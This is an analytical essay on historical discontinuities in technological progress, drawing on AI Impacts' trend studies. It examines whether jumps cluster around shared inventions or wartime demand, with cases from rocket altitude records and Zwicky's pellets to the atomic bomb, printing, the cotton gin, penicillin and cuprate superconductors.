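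The altitude record has no such entry requirement, since any height counts. Rockets entered it in October 1942, when a V-2 reached 85 km, about twice as high as the shells of the Paris Gun in 1918. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) measures this as a jump of 120 years, and gives 11 years for a V-2 that reached 174.6 km in 1944. Neither figure is robust. The 120-year figure is based on a linear trend since the balloons of 1783. On an exponential trend over the same period, the 1942 launch was just under ten years early and would not count as a jump.

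From 1946 until the summer of 1957, rockets reached greater altitudes without any surprising progress. The R-7 set an altitude record of perhaps 1,340 km, which was roughly on trend because the record had included rockets for fifteen years. In another metric, the same missile was about 500 years ahead of trend.

### The pellets

The altitude record did jump two months later, if the usual account of the pellets is right. The pellets were the project of Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astronomer at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), who wanted to make artificial meteors. Astronomers could learn about the upper atmosphere by watching meteors burn, and they would learn more if they knew a meteor's composition and weight beforehand.

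In 1946 Zwicky proposed making meteors with shaped charges, which armies already used against tanks. A shaped charge is a block of explosive with a hollow in one face, usually lined with metal. The explosion collapses the lining and drives part of it forward at 10 km a second or more. An object needs 11.2 km a second to escape the Earth's gravity, so Zwicky thought some of the metal might never fall back if a rocket first carried the charge above most of the air.

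Zwicky first tried this on 17 December 1946 with a captured V-2. The rocket rose to 188 km, higher than the German record of 1944, but the charges failed to go off. Drew Ex Machina's *Fritz Zwicky's Solar Orbiting Pellets* (2017) suggests a wiring error. In *The First Shots Into Interplanetary Space* (1958), Zwicky blamed the failure for the next ten years of refusals, because it encouraged experts who doubted that the method would work or that telescopes could record the results.

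Zwicky got a second chance in the late summer of 1957, when Maurice Dubin of the US Air Force offered him spare room in the nose of an Aerobee, a small research rocket. Zwicky's team supplied one charge, and groups under Thomas Poulter of Stanford University and John Rinehart of the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory supplied two more. The Aerobee took off from New Mexico on the night of 16 October. After 55 seconds its tip separated and slowly turned over, so the charges pointed above the horizon. They exploded 36 seconds later, at a height of about 85 km.

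Cameras recorded a green flash and two bright streaks coming from it. Zwicky put the speed of the faster material at 15 km a second or more. He calculated that a particle one millimetre thick would lose less than a hundredth of its energy in the thin air above, and concluded that the pellets had gone into orbit around the Sun. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, twelve days before. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a headline of the time: "Earth's Gravity Finally Beaten!"

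AI Impacts found nobody who disputed the claim and accepted it. It estimated that the pellets were 864,000 km away after a day, more than six hundred times as far as any earlier object had gone. That makes the jump 35 years, or 66 years if the greatest distance the pellets would ever reach is counted at once.

Jonathan McDowell disputes this in *Zwicky's Pellets* (2017), relying on an analysis that R. McCrosky of the Smithsonian observatory published in 1961. McCrosky traced the two streaks to Poulter's and Rinehart's charges, which implies that Zwicky's charge did not work. McDowell argues that the aluminium from the other two charges would have glowed only as it burned up on its way down through the air. Poulter's material did exceed 11.2 km a second, but if McDowell is right, it was heading towards the Earth. McDowell adds that Zwicky never published a scientific paper on the experiment.

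Zwicky had an answer to one step of this argument. He wrote that aluminium from such a charge would react with the explosion's gases and glow even in a vacuum, so a visible streak need not have been heading downwards. Other evidence favours McDowell, and the pellets probably never left Earth. *Photographic Observations of a Low-Density Iron Artificial Meteoroid* (Harvey, 1966) describes the product of the 1957 shot as balls of aluminium dust, which air slows much more than the solid particle in Zwicky's calculation. McCrosky also used the shot to estimate how efficiently meteors turn kinetic energy into light, which makes sense only if the metal was burning up in the atmosphere.

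Removing them from the record would not necessarily remove the jump. Record altitudes grew by about 20 per cent a year from 1942 until the R-7. An object that travelled as far as the Moon in early 1959, when the first spacecraft went into orbit around the Sun, would have been almost thirty years ahead of that trend. Satellites and probes that went part of the way would have divided the gain into smaller jumps.

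Even if Zwicky was right, the date of his success has little to do with the state of rocketry in 1957. The Aerobee rose to only 114 km, well below the V-2s of 1944, and the charges went off at about the height a V-2 had reached in 1942. The explosive supplied the speed, and the rocket was needed to get above the dense air. A good enough rocket had been available in 1946, so with a working firing circuit the jump might have come eleven years earlier.

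### Whether the rockets share a lineage

The Aerobee was developed separately from the V-2, although it looks like a small relative. According to NASA (2023), it descends from the WAC Corporal, which engineers at Caltech's rocket laboratory began to design in December 1944 after the US Army Signal Corps asked for a rocket that could lift 25 pounds of weather instruments to 100,000 feet. The WAC Corporal first flew in September 1945, seven months before the Americans launched their first captured V-2. The Aerobee of 1947 was larger, but it came from the same manufacturers and used the same propellants.

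The V-2 still influenced this line of work. News that Germany was building large rockets had prompted the American project that produced the WAC Corporal. After the war, American scientists learned to build rocket instruments by flying them on captured V-2s. A vehicle called Bumper combined the two rockets, with a V-2 as its first stage and a WAC Corporal as its second. It reached about 400 km in February 1949.

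The evidence for a link between the V-2 and the R-7 is less detailed. NASA says the V-2 was a great stimulus to both Russian and American rocketry. It also says the Soviet Union took a large group of V-2 production staff, while the Americans got most of the development engineers. This supports a common influence but does not show how much of the V-2's design survived in the R-7.

The V-2, the Aerobee and the R-7 are therefore best described as separate designs that used the same principle, with the V-2 as an early success that encouraged the other two. That is enough to count the rocket as their shared enabling invention.

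### Jets in the air and on the ground

The Fairey Delta 2 is harder to connect to the rockets. Peter Twiss flew it at 1,132 miles an hour on 10 March 1956, beating the previous record by 310 miles an hour. Airspeed records had been rising by about 16 miles an hour a year, so the jump equals 19 years of progress at that rate. From then until 1965, the records rose by 129 miles an hour a year.

Jet aircraft had been flying for well over a decade by 1956, so the arrival of the jet engine cannot explain the date of the jump. RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2* describes a research aircraft for flight near and above the speed of sound, with a triangular wing and an afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the engine's exhaust. The jump owes more to supersonic aircraft design than to the jet engine itself. The rules may also have contributed, because the series covers only official records by aircraft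 that could take off under their own power. That excluded the American rocket planes that larger aircraft carried up and released in flight. Including them might have made the jump smaller or removed it.

Supersonic flight took another seventeen years to affect the record for crossing the Atlantic. The Fairey Delta 2 had flown at about 984 knots in 1956, so most of the wait was for an aircraft that could sustain such a speed across an ocean. According to the RAF Museum, engineers modified the Fairey Delta 2 from 1959 to help develop Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Concorde crossed the Atlantic at an average of 1,035 knots in 1973, a jump of 19 years. The SR-71, an American spy plane, averaged 1,569 knots in 1974, a further jump of 21 years.

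Neither of these later jumps is robust. AI Impacts had no transatlantic records for the fifteen years before Concorde, and a gap in the data can make steady progress look sudden. To check this, the researchers supposed that somebody had crossed in 1965 as fast as the best subsonic flight of 1979, which used an aircraft dating from 1965. Even then, Concorde would have been about twenty years early. The 1979 flight is also a sign that people were no longer trying very hard for this record, since the aircraft could probably have set it years earlier.

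For the land speed record, the threshold was a rule about which vehicles counted. Craig Breedlove drove the jet-powered Spirit of America at 407 miles an hour in September 1963, but officials did not at first accept the result, because the car had three wheels and its engine did not drive any of them. In December 1964 the two governing bodies agreed to recognise any vehicle that ran on wheels. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* found that the rate of progress rose from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour per year at about the time jet cars took over.

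That is a dramatic change of pace, but the jumps are doubtful because they depend on how the trend is drawn. If the whole history of land speed is treated as one straight line, it has no jumps of ten years or more. If it is treated as several lines, it has four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. Jet cars, not rocket cars, made all four. None is among the catalogue's 88 discontinuities.

### Thresholds and the spread of dates

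The table groups the jumps by technology. The entry for the first human spaceflight, by Yuri Gagarin in 1961, comes from a later study, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022).

| Technology | Event | Metric | Date | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | Alcock and Brown's flight | Speed across the Atlantic | 1919 | 351 |
| Rocket | V-2 | Altitude | 1942 | 120 |
| Rocket | V-2 | Altitude | 1944 | 11 |
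| Rocket | R-7 | Speed of military payloads across the Atlantic | August 1957 | about 500 |
| Rocket and shaped charge | Pellets | Altitude | October 1957 | 35, if they escaped |
| Rocket | Gagarin's flight | Altitude reached by a person | 1961 | 23 |
| Supersonic jet | Fairey Delta 2 | Airspeed | March 1956 | 19 |
| Supersonic jet | Concorde | Speed of passengers across the Atlantic | 1973 | 19 |
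| Supersonic jet | SR-71 | Speed of passengers across the Atlantic | 1974 | 21 |

The Fairey Delta 2 does not belong in a cluster with the rockets. Its jump came from a wing and an engine suited to supersonic flight, and the principle that jets and rockets share does not explain it. Nothing suggests that the R-7 or the Aerobee would have flown any later without the Delta 2.

The R-7 and the pellets, two months apart, nominally meet the three conditions. They are the best pair in the record so far, and rocketry does connect them, but the pair is weak. The pellets probably fell back to Earth, and the dates are close mostly by luck. If the pellets did escape, they did so in 1957 rather than 1946 because of a failed circuit and some spare room in a nose cone.

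The case for the rocket is stronger over a longer period. Gagarin's launcher was developed from the R-7, so closely related rockets produced jumps in two different metrics less than four years apart. His jump shrinks from 23 years to 5 when compared with the rapid progress of the X-15, the newest American rocket plane. Bumper had flown higher than his 327 km twelve years earlier, but the record for people required a rocket that could carry someone up and bring them back alive.

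Threshold crossing thus produces jumps but makes clusters less likely. A technology enters each metric only when it meets a particular condition, such as crossing an ocean, keeping a pilot alive or satisfying the wording of a rule, and it meets these conditions at different times. The delay between two jumps depends on how much harder the second condition is to meet and how quickly the technology is improving. The rocket's jump in transatlantic speed came fifteen years after its first jump in altitude. Faster progress in range would have shortened this delay without any change to either metric.

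## Jumps made in wartime, 1918 and 1943 to 1945

Governments at war pay for machines that nobody would buy in peacetime, so jumps might bunch together in wartime without sharing an invention. The AI Impacts record has three jumps of more than a century from the world wars, not counting the V-2 rocket's jump: the Paris Gun in 1918, an explosive flash lamp in 1943 and the first nuclear weapons in 1945. The lamp and the bomb may share an origin, because scientists on the American bomb project used such lamps to photograph their explosives.

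### The Paris Gun

The Paris Gun was a German artillery piece that shelled Paris in 1918 from about 120 km away. Its shells rose to 42.3 km, while the previous altitude record, about 17 km, belonged to a German naval gun of 1914. AI Impacts measured the gain against a straight line from the hydrogen balloon of 1783, which reached 2.7 km. The record rose by about 110 metres a year between 1783 and 1914, and at that rate another 25.3 km would have taken 231 years. It took four, so the jump was 227 years. On an exponential trend through the same points, the jump is only about 60 years. Other guns may have broken the record between 1914 and 1918, but AI Impacts thought they were unlikely to bring the jump below ten years.

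The gun's designers wanted range, which required the shell to fly high. Without air resistance, a shell fired at 45 degrees rises to a quarter of its range, so one that lands 120 km away climbs about 30 km. That height alone would have put the gun more than a century ahead of the straight-line trend.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Porter, 2021) traces the project to late 1916, when the technical manager of the arms maker Krupp proposed to General Ludendorff a gun with a range of 100 km. The army gave Krupp no more than 14 months to have it ready for production. The shells had to leave the barrel at 1,500 metres a second, which required an exceptionally long barrel. Krupp saved time by starting from surplus naval guns.

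The Paris Gun was a failure as a weapon. According to *Paris Gun*, an entry on the spaceflight reference site Astronautix, a 180 kg powder charge threw a 120 kg shell that contained only 7 kg of explosive. Between March and August 1918, three guns fired 351 shells, containing about two and a half tonnes of explosive in total, and killed 256 people. The barrels wore out quickly, and the guns could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. They were probably meant to frighten Parisians.

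Grace suggested that such a gun might have been feasible for some time but not worth building. The short schedule and the use of surplus naval guns support this, since Krupp had little time to invent anything fundamental. The Treaty of Versailles banned the gun, and in the 1930s the German army became interested in rockets partly as a replacement, which led to the V-2. The German military's wish for long-range bombardment therefore contributed to two altitude jumps, 24 years apart, from very different technologies.

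### Where the argon flash came from

An argon flash is a lamp powered by a small charge of high explosive, which destroys it. The explosion sends a shock wave through argon gas and knocks electrons off the atoms. As the electrons rejoin the atoms, the gas gives off ultraviolet light, which the surrounding argon absorbs. Argon takes little energy to heat, so it reaches about 25,000 K, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 K in arc lamps. Doubling the temperature of a glowing surface makes it give off sixteen times as much energy.

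AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* (2020) tracks the highest power per unit area from any artificial source. Focused sunlight was the most intense source for most of history, followed by burning magnesium and electric arcs. The argon flash was about 45 times as intense as the best arc lamp of 1936. The record had grown by at most about 0.4 per cent a year since the burning glasses of ancient Greece, so the jump equalled about 1,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The researchers did not count the jump as robust because they had estimated that rate from only a handful of light sources over more than two thousand years.

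AI Impacts attributes the lamp to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. If that were right, one body of explosives research would have produced jumps in two unrelated metrics within about two years. But the history AI Impacts cites, now published as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *High-Speed Photography* (2017), mentions argon flashes only as one of several "new and improved" techniques at the project's Los Alamos laboratory.

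The lamp is older than the project. Winning and Edgerton (1952), in *Explosive Argon Flashlamp*, describe pictures that two French researchers, Michel-Lévy and Muraour, published in 1937. The pictures showed an explosive deforming a block of lead, lit by the glow of a shock wave in argon. The French lamp was a cellophane tube of argon above a brass cylinder that held at most 5 cubic centimetres of explosive. According to Winning and Edgerton, this type of lamp gave flashes of 300 to 600 million candlepower that lasted 4 to 20 microseconds. Their own lamp, fifteen years later, peaked at about 200 million. *Pre 1940 Shock papers* (2019), a bibliography, lists earlier work on the basic science, from 1934, in which Michel-Lévy and Muraour traced the light of a detonation to its shock wave.

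Candlepower does not measure intensity per unit of area, so these figures do not fit directly into AI Impacts' series. But the mechanism was the same, and the jump probably belongs in 1937 or earlier. Moving it there hardly changes its size but puts it before the war and before the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938.

The argon flash could probably have come even sooner. Film-makers and explosives manufacturers were already asking for very short, bright flashes in the 1910s and 1920s, and TNT and argon were available. AI Impacts could not tell whether nobody had thought of the method or nobody wanted a flash badly enough to use explosives. Peak intensity was a by-product, as altitude was for the Paris Gun, because photographers needed enough light during a few millionths of a second and cared little about how small a spot it could be focused on.

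### What the flash did for the bomb

Los Alamos needed such flashes because of a problem with plutonium. The laboratory had planned to fire one piece of nuclear material into another, as in a gun. Brown and Borovina (2021) explain in *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* that by the summer of 1944 this was clearly impractical for plutonium from the new reactors. Its atoms split spontaneously so often that the chain reaction would start before the pieces came together. The alternative was implosion, in which explosives surround a ball of plutonium and compress it within microseconds.

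An explosion normally spreads outwards from where it starts. The laboratory built "lenses" from two explosives to turn several of these spreading waves into one that closed in evenly. Detonation travels at about 8 km a second in Composition B and about 5 in Baratol. The designers put more of the slow explosive along the shorter paths, so that every part of the wave reached the centre's surface at the same moment. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *trinity cameras*, they checked the timing and symmetry using techniques including photography by explosive flash.

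The lamp therefore helped engineers develop one kind of bomb, but the jump in explosive power did not depend on it. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima used the simpler gun method instead of implosion, and was still thousands of times as powerful as TNT by weight. Other American researchers used argon flashes during the war to photograph underwater explosions, in work unrelated to nuclear weapons.

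The flash, the bomb and Zwicky's pellets of 1957 shared some expertise, which is a weaker connection than a common enabling invention. Brown and Borovina credit the wartime work with opening up uses of precision explosives in oil wells, demolition and space travel. James Tuck, a British physicist who helped design the lenses, had earlier worked on shaped charges, the kind of device that fired Zwicky's pellets. Defining the invention more broadly, as "precise control of explosives", would put all three projects in one group spanning three metric families and about twenty years. But people had known since the 1880s that a hollow concentrates an explosion, the flash came before the lenses, and the bomb's extra power came from fission.

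### Why the bomb was so powerful

Of the three wartime jumps, the one in explosive power is by far the hardest to dismiss. From gunpowder in about the year 800 to hexanitrobenzene, the best chemical explosive in the series, power by weight rose from 0.5 to 1.85 times that of TNT, or a little over 0.11 per cent a year. At this rate, reaching the nuclear bomb's 4,500 times TNT would have taken about 6,800 years, which AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rounds to seven thousand. Extrapolating from a straight line, or from an exponential curve that leaves out early gunpowder, still gives more than three thousand years. The comparison understates the gain, because it counts the whole weight of the nuclear bomb but only the filling of a conventional one.

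Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, whereas fission releases it by splitting atomic nuclei. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* puts the energy in one kilogram of uranium-235 at 17,000 tons of TNT, about 17 million times that of the same weight of TNT. Early bombs achieved very little of this advantage. A 20-kiloton bomb (20,000 tons of TNT) released the energy of little more than a kilogram of uranium but weighed over four tonnes.

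Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, argued that the first nuclear weapons had to be very powerful because there is no nuclear explosion below the critical mass, the minimum amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction under given conditions. The writer Gwern objected in the comments that weak nuclear weapons are possible. Poor-quality plutonium can blow itself apart early, and the American Davy Crockett had a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT.

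The objection holds for total yield but is much weaker for power per weight. The Davy Crockett was a small weapon, hundreds of times as powerful as TNT by weight, and it came long after 1945. A badly designed early bomb could have performed much worse than the real ones, but it would have had to be more than a thousand times worse to stay on the old trend.

Unlike the Paris Gun and the argon flash, the atomic bomb could not have come much earlier. Most physicists thought nuclear weapons plausible only from about 1939. Even in April 1943, according to the project history *Technical Review to August 1944*, experiments had not fully confirmed that a bomb would work. The American government was by then spending heavily on it, hoping to end the war and fearing that Germany would build one first. It spent about 1 per cent of a year's national output in total, spread over several years. About half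 the money went on enriching uranium by several methods in parallel, which makes sense mainly when speed is a priority. The war probably led to the bomb being built sooner, but the jump was as large as it was because of the physics.

### Why the cost did not jump

The new bombs do not seem to have been cheaper than earlier explosives. AI Impacts compared their costs, in 2014 dollars, for the energy equivalent of one ton of TNT.

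| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, about 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, about 1920 | $10,400 |
| Early nuclear bomb, cost of one more | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs, average including development | $111,000 |
| Planned American nuclear weapons, 2013 | $400 |

The average divides about $20 billion by the nine bombs the United States had built by 1946, assuming 20 kilotons each. The cost of one more bomb is less certain because it relies on an anecdote. Just before take-off, an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki bomber whether he knew what his bomb had cost, and the pilot answered about $25 million, or $335 million in 2014 money. AI Impacts also had no long series of earlier prices, so it could not measure a jump in years. It could conclude only that a large improvement in energy per dollar looks unlikely.

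In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (2015), Grace considered a general explanation for this. If projects gradually become cheaper, people will carry out each one as soon as it is a reasonably good deal, so none will suddenly become a spectacular deal. She rejected this explanation for nuclear weapons because nobody had been waiting for their price to fall, and even physicists had generally thought them impossible a few years earlier. She found some support for another explanation, that people search hard for small improvements in what they care about most, which leaves less room for jumps in cost than in weight.

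Her other post offers what seems a better explanation for the high cost. The United States could have built the bomb more cheaply by waiting, but it paid for speed, and could keep paying more for speed until most of the bomb's cost advantage was gone. This explanation fits the use of several enrichment methods in parallel, the lower cost of other countries' later programmes, and the very low figure for 2013, though that figure is a rough estimate and some of the planned weapons may have been refurbished old ones.

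Energy per dollar leaves out the cost of delivery. Delivering twenty thousand tons of TNT would take two thousand flights by bombers carrying ten tons each, while an equivalent nuclear bomb needed one. Grace thought the full cost of using weapons might have fallen more abruptly than the cost of the explosive. The prices in the table also omit the casings and other parts of conventional bombs.

### Telling a common demand from a common invention

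Grace observed that the Second World War made all military technologies more worth paying for. This suggests a rival explanation, that a sudden rise in demand could make jumps cluster by bringing forward several unrelated projects at once. The two robust events of 1918 and 1919 fit it fairly well. An army paid for the Paris Gun, and Alcock and Brown flew the Atlantic in a bomber but could not do so until the war ended. The gun and the aeroplane share no relevant invention, but the war affected the timing of both.

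The history of a machine's components can help show whether demand or a new invention caused a jump. If demand caused it, the parts should already have been available and the machine should have appeared soon after somebody agreed to pay for it, as happened with the Paris Gun. A jump caused by a new invention should follow a recent discovery and have been impossible before it at any price. Nuclear weapons fit this second pattern, although demand also affected when they appeared.

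The explanations also imply jumps in different metrics. If war caused the jumps, they should appear in whatever armies want, and the technologies behind them need not have anything in common. If an enabling invention caused them, they should appear wherever it is useful, including in civilian uses and in countries at peace. Progress after the war is a less reliable clue. A record that only a wartime buyer wanted may stand for decades, but treaties and later inventions also affect how long records last. For example, no later device of the same kind was much brighter than the argon flash, and the large increases in light intensity after 1960 came from lasers.

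Spending figures would help, but a rise in spending just before a jump may itself be a response to an invention. The United States spent so much on the bomb partly because physicists could see how powerful it would be. Comparing budgets with jump dates would wrongly count such spending as evidence for demand alone.

Demand alone is also an incomplete explanation. Air forces badly wanted faster aircraft in both world wars, yet the official airspeed record has no jump of ten years or more before 1956. Secrecy and the pause in official record-setting could have temporarily hidden a wartime jump, but it should then have appeared in the first postwar records.

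## Printing, penicillin and superconductors followed across several measures

The first nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful as TNT by weight, but the energy they released was probably no cheaper. A jump in one measure of an invention therefore does not guarantee a jump in another. AI Impacts tracked three other famous inventions on at least two measures each: the printing press, Eli Whitney's cotton gin and penicillin. If jumps spread from one measure to another, these cases are fairly likely to show it, because the measures are closely connected. For example, people buy more books when books get cheaper, whereas building longer bridges does not make ships faster.

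### Books and their prices

Europeans were already printing from carved wooden blocks when Johannes Gutenberg invented his press around 1439. His main advance was a hand mould for metal type, which let printers assemble a page from ready-made letters instead of carving it. The ideal measure would be something like pages produced per worker per hour, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* found no such series from before printing. It used the number of books made in Western Europe and the inflation-adjusted price of books in England instead.

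The output figures come from *Charting the “Rise of the West”* (2009), in which Buringh and Van Zanden estimated book production over thirteen centuries. They estimated manuscript production from a sample of known manuscripts, corrected for over-represented places and periods. For printed books, they counted titles in library catalogues and multiplied by an assumed number of copies per edition, which rose from 100 in the 1450s to 500 by 1500.

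By these estimates, Western Europe produced 2.75 million books in the fourteenth century and 17.6 million in the fifteenth. Output had doubled about every 104 years since the year 600, and at that rate a 6.4-fold increase would have taken about 280 years. It took 100, so the jump was 180 years ahead of the earlier trend. The estimate for the hundred years up to 1550 shows a further jump of 138 years.

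These numbers look less impressive beside the rest of the series, which has jumps of 161 years in 900 and 134 years in 1200, long before Gutenberg. The data points are a century apart until 1500, so they cannot show whether output jumped in any particular decade. The medieval estimates also depend on many correction factors. Buringh and Van Zanden explained almost 60 per cent of the variation in medieval output per person by the numbers of universities and monasteries and the growth of towns. The earlier trend therefore probably reflects demand for books more than the speed of copying. Grace did not count the jump as robust, and thought the press more clearly affected the pace of growth, with output doubling every 43 years after its arrival.

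Gregory Clark, the economic historian who compiled the price series, found only 32 prices from before 1450 and could not adjust them well for the size and quality of each manuscript. Real prices fell sharply after printing arrived, but they had also fallen sharply around 1350, possibly because paper was replacing parchment. If the trend before printing is measured from after that first fall, printing counts as a jump across a wide range of plausible earlier rates of decline, but if the trend includes the first fall, printing may only have continued a long decline. AI Impacts considered the data too poor to decide whether printing caused a jump in price.

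Nuño Sempere, who also studied the Great Eastern, objected to this treatment of printing. He argued that the robustness test excludes jumps that probably happened but left poor or ambiguous data, such as the fall in book prices. His objection is reasonable, because "not robust" means only that the evidence is too weak to be sure. Other evidence suggests that copying itself became far cheaper. In 1483 the Ripoli Press in Florence charged three florins per section to print a translation of Plato and produced 1,025 copies. A scribe might have charged one florin per section for a single copy, so each printed copy cost about 1/340 as much.

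Buyers saw a smaller and slower change. Writing for the London School of Economics, Dittmar and Seabold reported that book prices fell by 2.4 per cent a year for over a century, rather than all at once. That adds up to about 91 per cent in a hundred years. Marginal Revolution's *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550* (2025) attributes some of the decline to printing, which encouraged shorter and simpler books for poorer, less literate readers. After adjusting for content and format, Dittmar and Seabold put the decline at 1.7 per cent a year, according to Conversable Economist's *What Did Gutenberg's Printing Press Actually Change* (2019). That adds up to about 82 per cent in a century. Dutch prices fell faster, by around four-fifths between the 1460s and 1485, but that series has no trend from before printing to compare them with.

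Even if Sempere is right about prices, both jumps would be in the book trade. Buringh and Van Zanden think output probably rose because prices fell and more people could read, so the jump in output would be partly a consequence of the jump in price. Two linked jumps within one industry would be much less than a cluster across unrelated metrics.

### Whitney's cotton gin

A cotton gin separates cotton fibre from its seeds. Earlier gins pinched the fibre off between rollers, while Whitney's gin of 1793 used wire teeth to pull it through a metal grate. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* compares gins by the pounds of cotton one worker could process in a day. The foot gin processed 32.5 pounds in 1747, Joseph Eve's mill-powered gin 125 pounds in 1788, and an improved version of Whitney's gin 333 pounds in 1795. Output grew by about 3.3 per cent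 a year between the foot gin and Eve's gin. At that rate, the step to 333 pounds would have taken about 30 years. It took seven, so the jump was equivalent to 23 years of progress at the earlier rate.

The researchers had no believable figure for Whitney's original machine. They calculated that it was a jump of 25 years at most, or 13 years if it supplied only half of the improvement since 1788.

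The data hardly support this much precision. Most of the figures are second-hand or third-hand reports. The two earlier gins each register as a jump of over a thousand years, perhaps only because the improvements before them left no record. Whitney claimed 1,250 pounds per worker for his gin, but DocsTeach's *Whitney Cotton Gin Patent* gives up to fifty pounds a day for a whole machine. Some figures may refer to raw cotton and others to the cleaned fibre, which weighs much less. If fifty pounds were the right figure to compare, Whitney's gin would have been less productive than Eve's and would not have set a record.

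Planters presumably cared more about the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cotton than about output per worker, but AI Impacts had no data on that cost. It could only list reasons why the cost might have differed from what output per worker suggests. Eve's gin was expensive and ran on wind, water or animal power, so output per worker makes it look better than it was. Foot gins required skilled workers and were dangerous. Whitney's gin damaged the fibre, and textile makers complained.

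Planters' choices are mixed evidence too. Most plantations had one of the new gins within about five years, yet the foot gin remained in use until the mid-1860s. According to DocsTeach, Whitney's gin was the first to clean short-staple cotton, which could be grown across much more of the South. But the historian Angela Lakwete, whose book was AI Impacts' main source, found that most planters were already cleaning it with foot gins.

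AI Impacts doubted that the cotton gin caused a large jump in cost, but thought a moderate one possible. The popular case for a dramatic effect relies on the growth of American cotton. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Eli Whitney and the Cotton Gin* puts exports at less than 150,000 pounds before the gin and more than 18 million by the turn of the century. Two figures so far apart in time cannot show when the growth began. AI Impacts found that production was already rising very fast just before the gin appeared in 1793 and continued on much the same path, although its series begins only in 1790. New machines for spinning and weaving were also increasing demand.

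### Penicillin and one disease

Doctors first treated a patient with penicillin in 1941, and American manufacturers were mass-producing it by 1944. It soon became the preferred drug for syphilis. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) considers four measures: the number of cases in the United States, the number of deaths, how well the treatment worked, and its total burden, including expense, time and suffering.

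Cases fell by about 80 per cent in fifteen years. The largest single change came in 1944 and equalled only four years of progress at the earlier rate. However, the data begin in 1941, so they show only three years of the trend before mass production.

The longer series for deaths, from 1916 to 2015, has no jump either. Its largest departure from trend was equal to five years of progress and came around 1940, two years before the United States had enough home-produced penicillin to treat ten patients, so something else must have started the decline. The Surgeon General had launched a national campaign against syphilis in 1938, with testing and a network of clinics, but the researchers found the timing strange and suspected that they had misunderstood something.

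Penicillin was not clearly better than the older treatment at curing patients who took it. The older treatment, a year-long course of arsenic and bismuth compounds, reportedly cured more than 90 per cent of patients who completed it. Among early penicillin patients, 85 per cent had negative blood tests after eleven months. That share fell to 60 per cent for patients treated after May 1944, according to a quotation in AI Impacts' notes, though the main text omits this drop. A negative blood test may not be equivalent to a cure, but the lower figure strengthens the conclusion that effectiveness did not jump.

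Penicillin was an improvement mainly because patients could bear the treatment. Perhaps only a quarter of those on arsenic and bismuth received enough to cure them, because the injections went on for so long and could be poisonous. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone finished. If arsenic and bismuth cured 90 per cent of the patients who received enough, and penicillin cured 60 to 85 per cent of those who finished, the share of all patients cured rose from about 22 per cent to roughly 60 to 85 per cent.

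*Penicillin and syphilis* (Grace, 2015) suggested that penicillin might represent at least thirty years of progress if little had changed since salvarsan, the arsenic drug of 1910. But under AI Impacts' later method, if the last record dated from 1910, an advance in 1943 would have to equal at least 43 years of progress to count as a jump. The earlier rate of progress is also hard to establish. Salvarsan was an enormous improvement on mercury, which had killed many patients, and including it in the trend makes penicillin less surprising. The 2020 study tentatively concluded that penicillin did not cause a large jump in costs.

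The main weakness of the penicillin case as evidence about clusters is that it covers only one disease, syphilis. Grace wrote that the only conscious reason for picking syphilis was that penicillin cures it. Doctors also used the drug against pneumonia, diphtheria, gonorrhoea and scarlet fever, and deaths from each could form a separate metric family. Simultaneous jumps in several of these families would be a true cluster, but AI Impacts did not look for any. There may be none, since sulfa drugs had already begun to reduce deaths from some infections in the 1930s.

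A very broad measure would not have settled the matter, because an invention can transform one part of a total and still leave the total on trend. Grace pointed out that syphilis was never common enough for its complete disappearance in one year to visibly change life expectancy.

### The copper-oxide superconductors

By contrast, the jump in superconductors is well documented, but AI Impacts followed it in only one measure. Between mercury in 1911 and a niobium-germanium compound in 1973, the highest superconducting temperature rose from 4.15 K to 23.2 K, or about 0.3 K a year. The accepted theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K. In 1986 a ceramic of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen reached 35 K. The gain of almost 12 K equalled about 39 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts subtracted the roughly 13 years since the previous record and recorded a jump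 of 26 years.

Grace thought this first cuprate was surprising mainly because of the theory, since its temperature was not radically above the trend. In 1987, the yttrium compound YBa2Cu3O7 made the 140-year jump to 93 K. Within about a year, a bismuth compound reached 105 K. This 12 K gain was the same size as the one in 1986, but the 93 K record had raised the average rate since 1911 to about 1.2 K a year, so the bismuth compound was only about ten years early, barely enough to count.

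The yttrium compound could also be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 K, because it superconducts at 93 K. Earlier superconductors generally needed liquid helium, which ASME's *Pressure Quenching Superconductors* describes as costly and complex to use. Liquid nitrogen is far cheaper, so the cost of keeping a superconductor cold must have dropped abruptly in 1987 for anyone who could use the new ceramic. At first hardly anyone could, because cuprates are brittle and engineers needed many years to turn them into long wires that carry large currents.

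The later uses came one at a time. In 2008 a cuprate cable about 600 metres long began carrying power in the electricity grid on Long Island, New York. In December 2017 the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory in Florida reached 32 tesla (the unit of magnetic field strength) using a fully superconducting magnet with cuprate tape in its inner coils. Magnets made only from the older niobium materials had reached only about 23.5 tesla, because stronger fields destroy their superconductivity. In September 2021 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems ran a large magnet at 20 tesla as a test for a planned fusion machine. The magnet used tape from the same family as the 1987 material.

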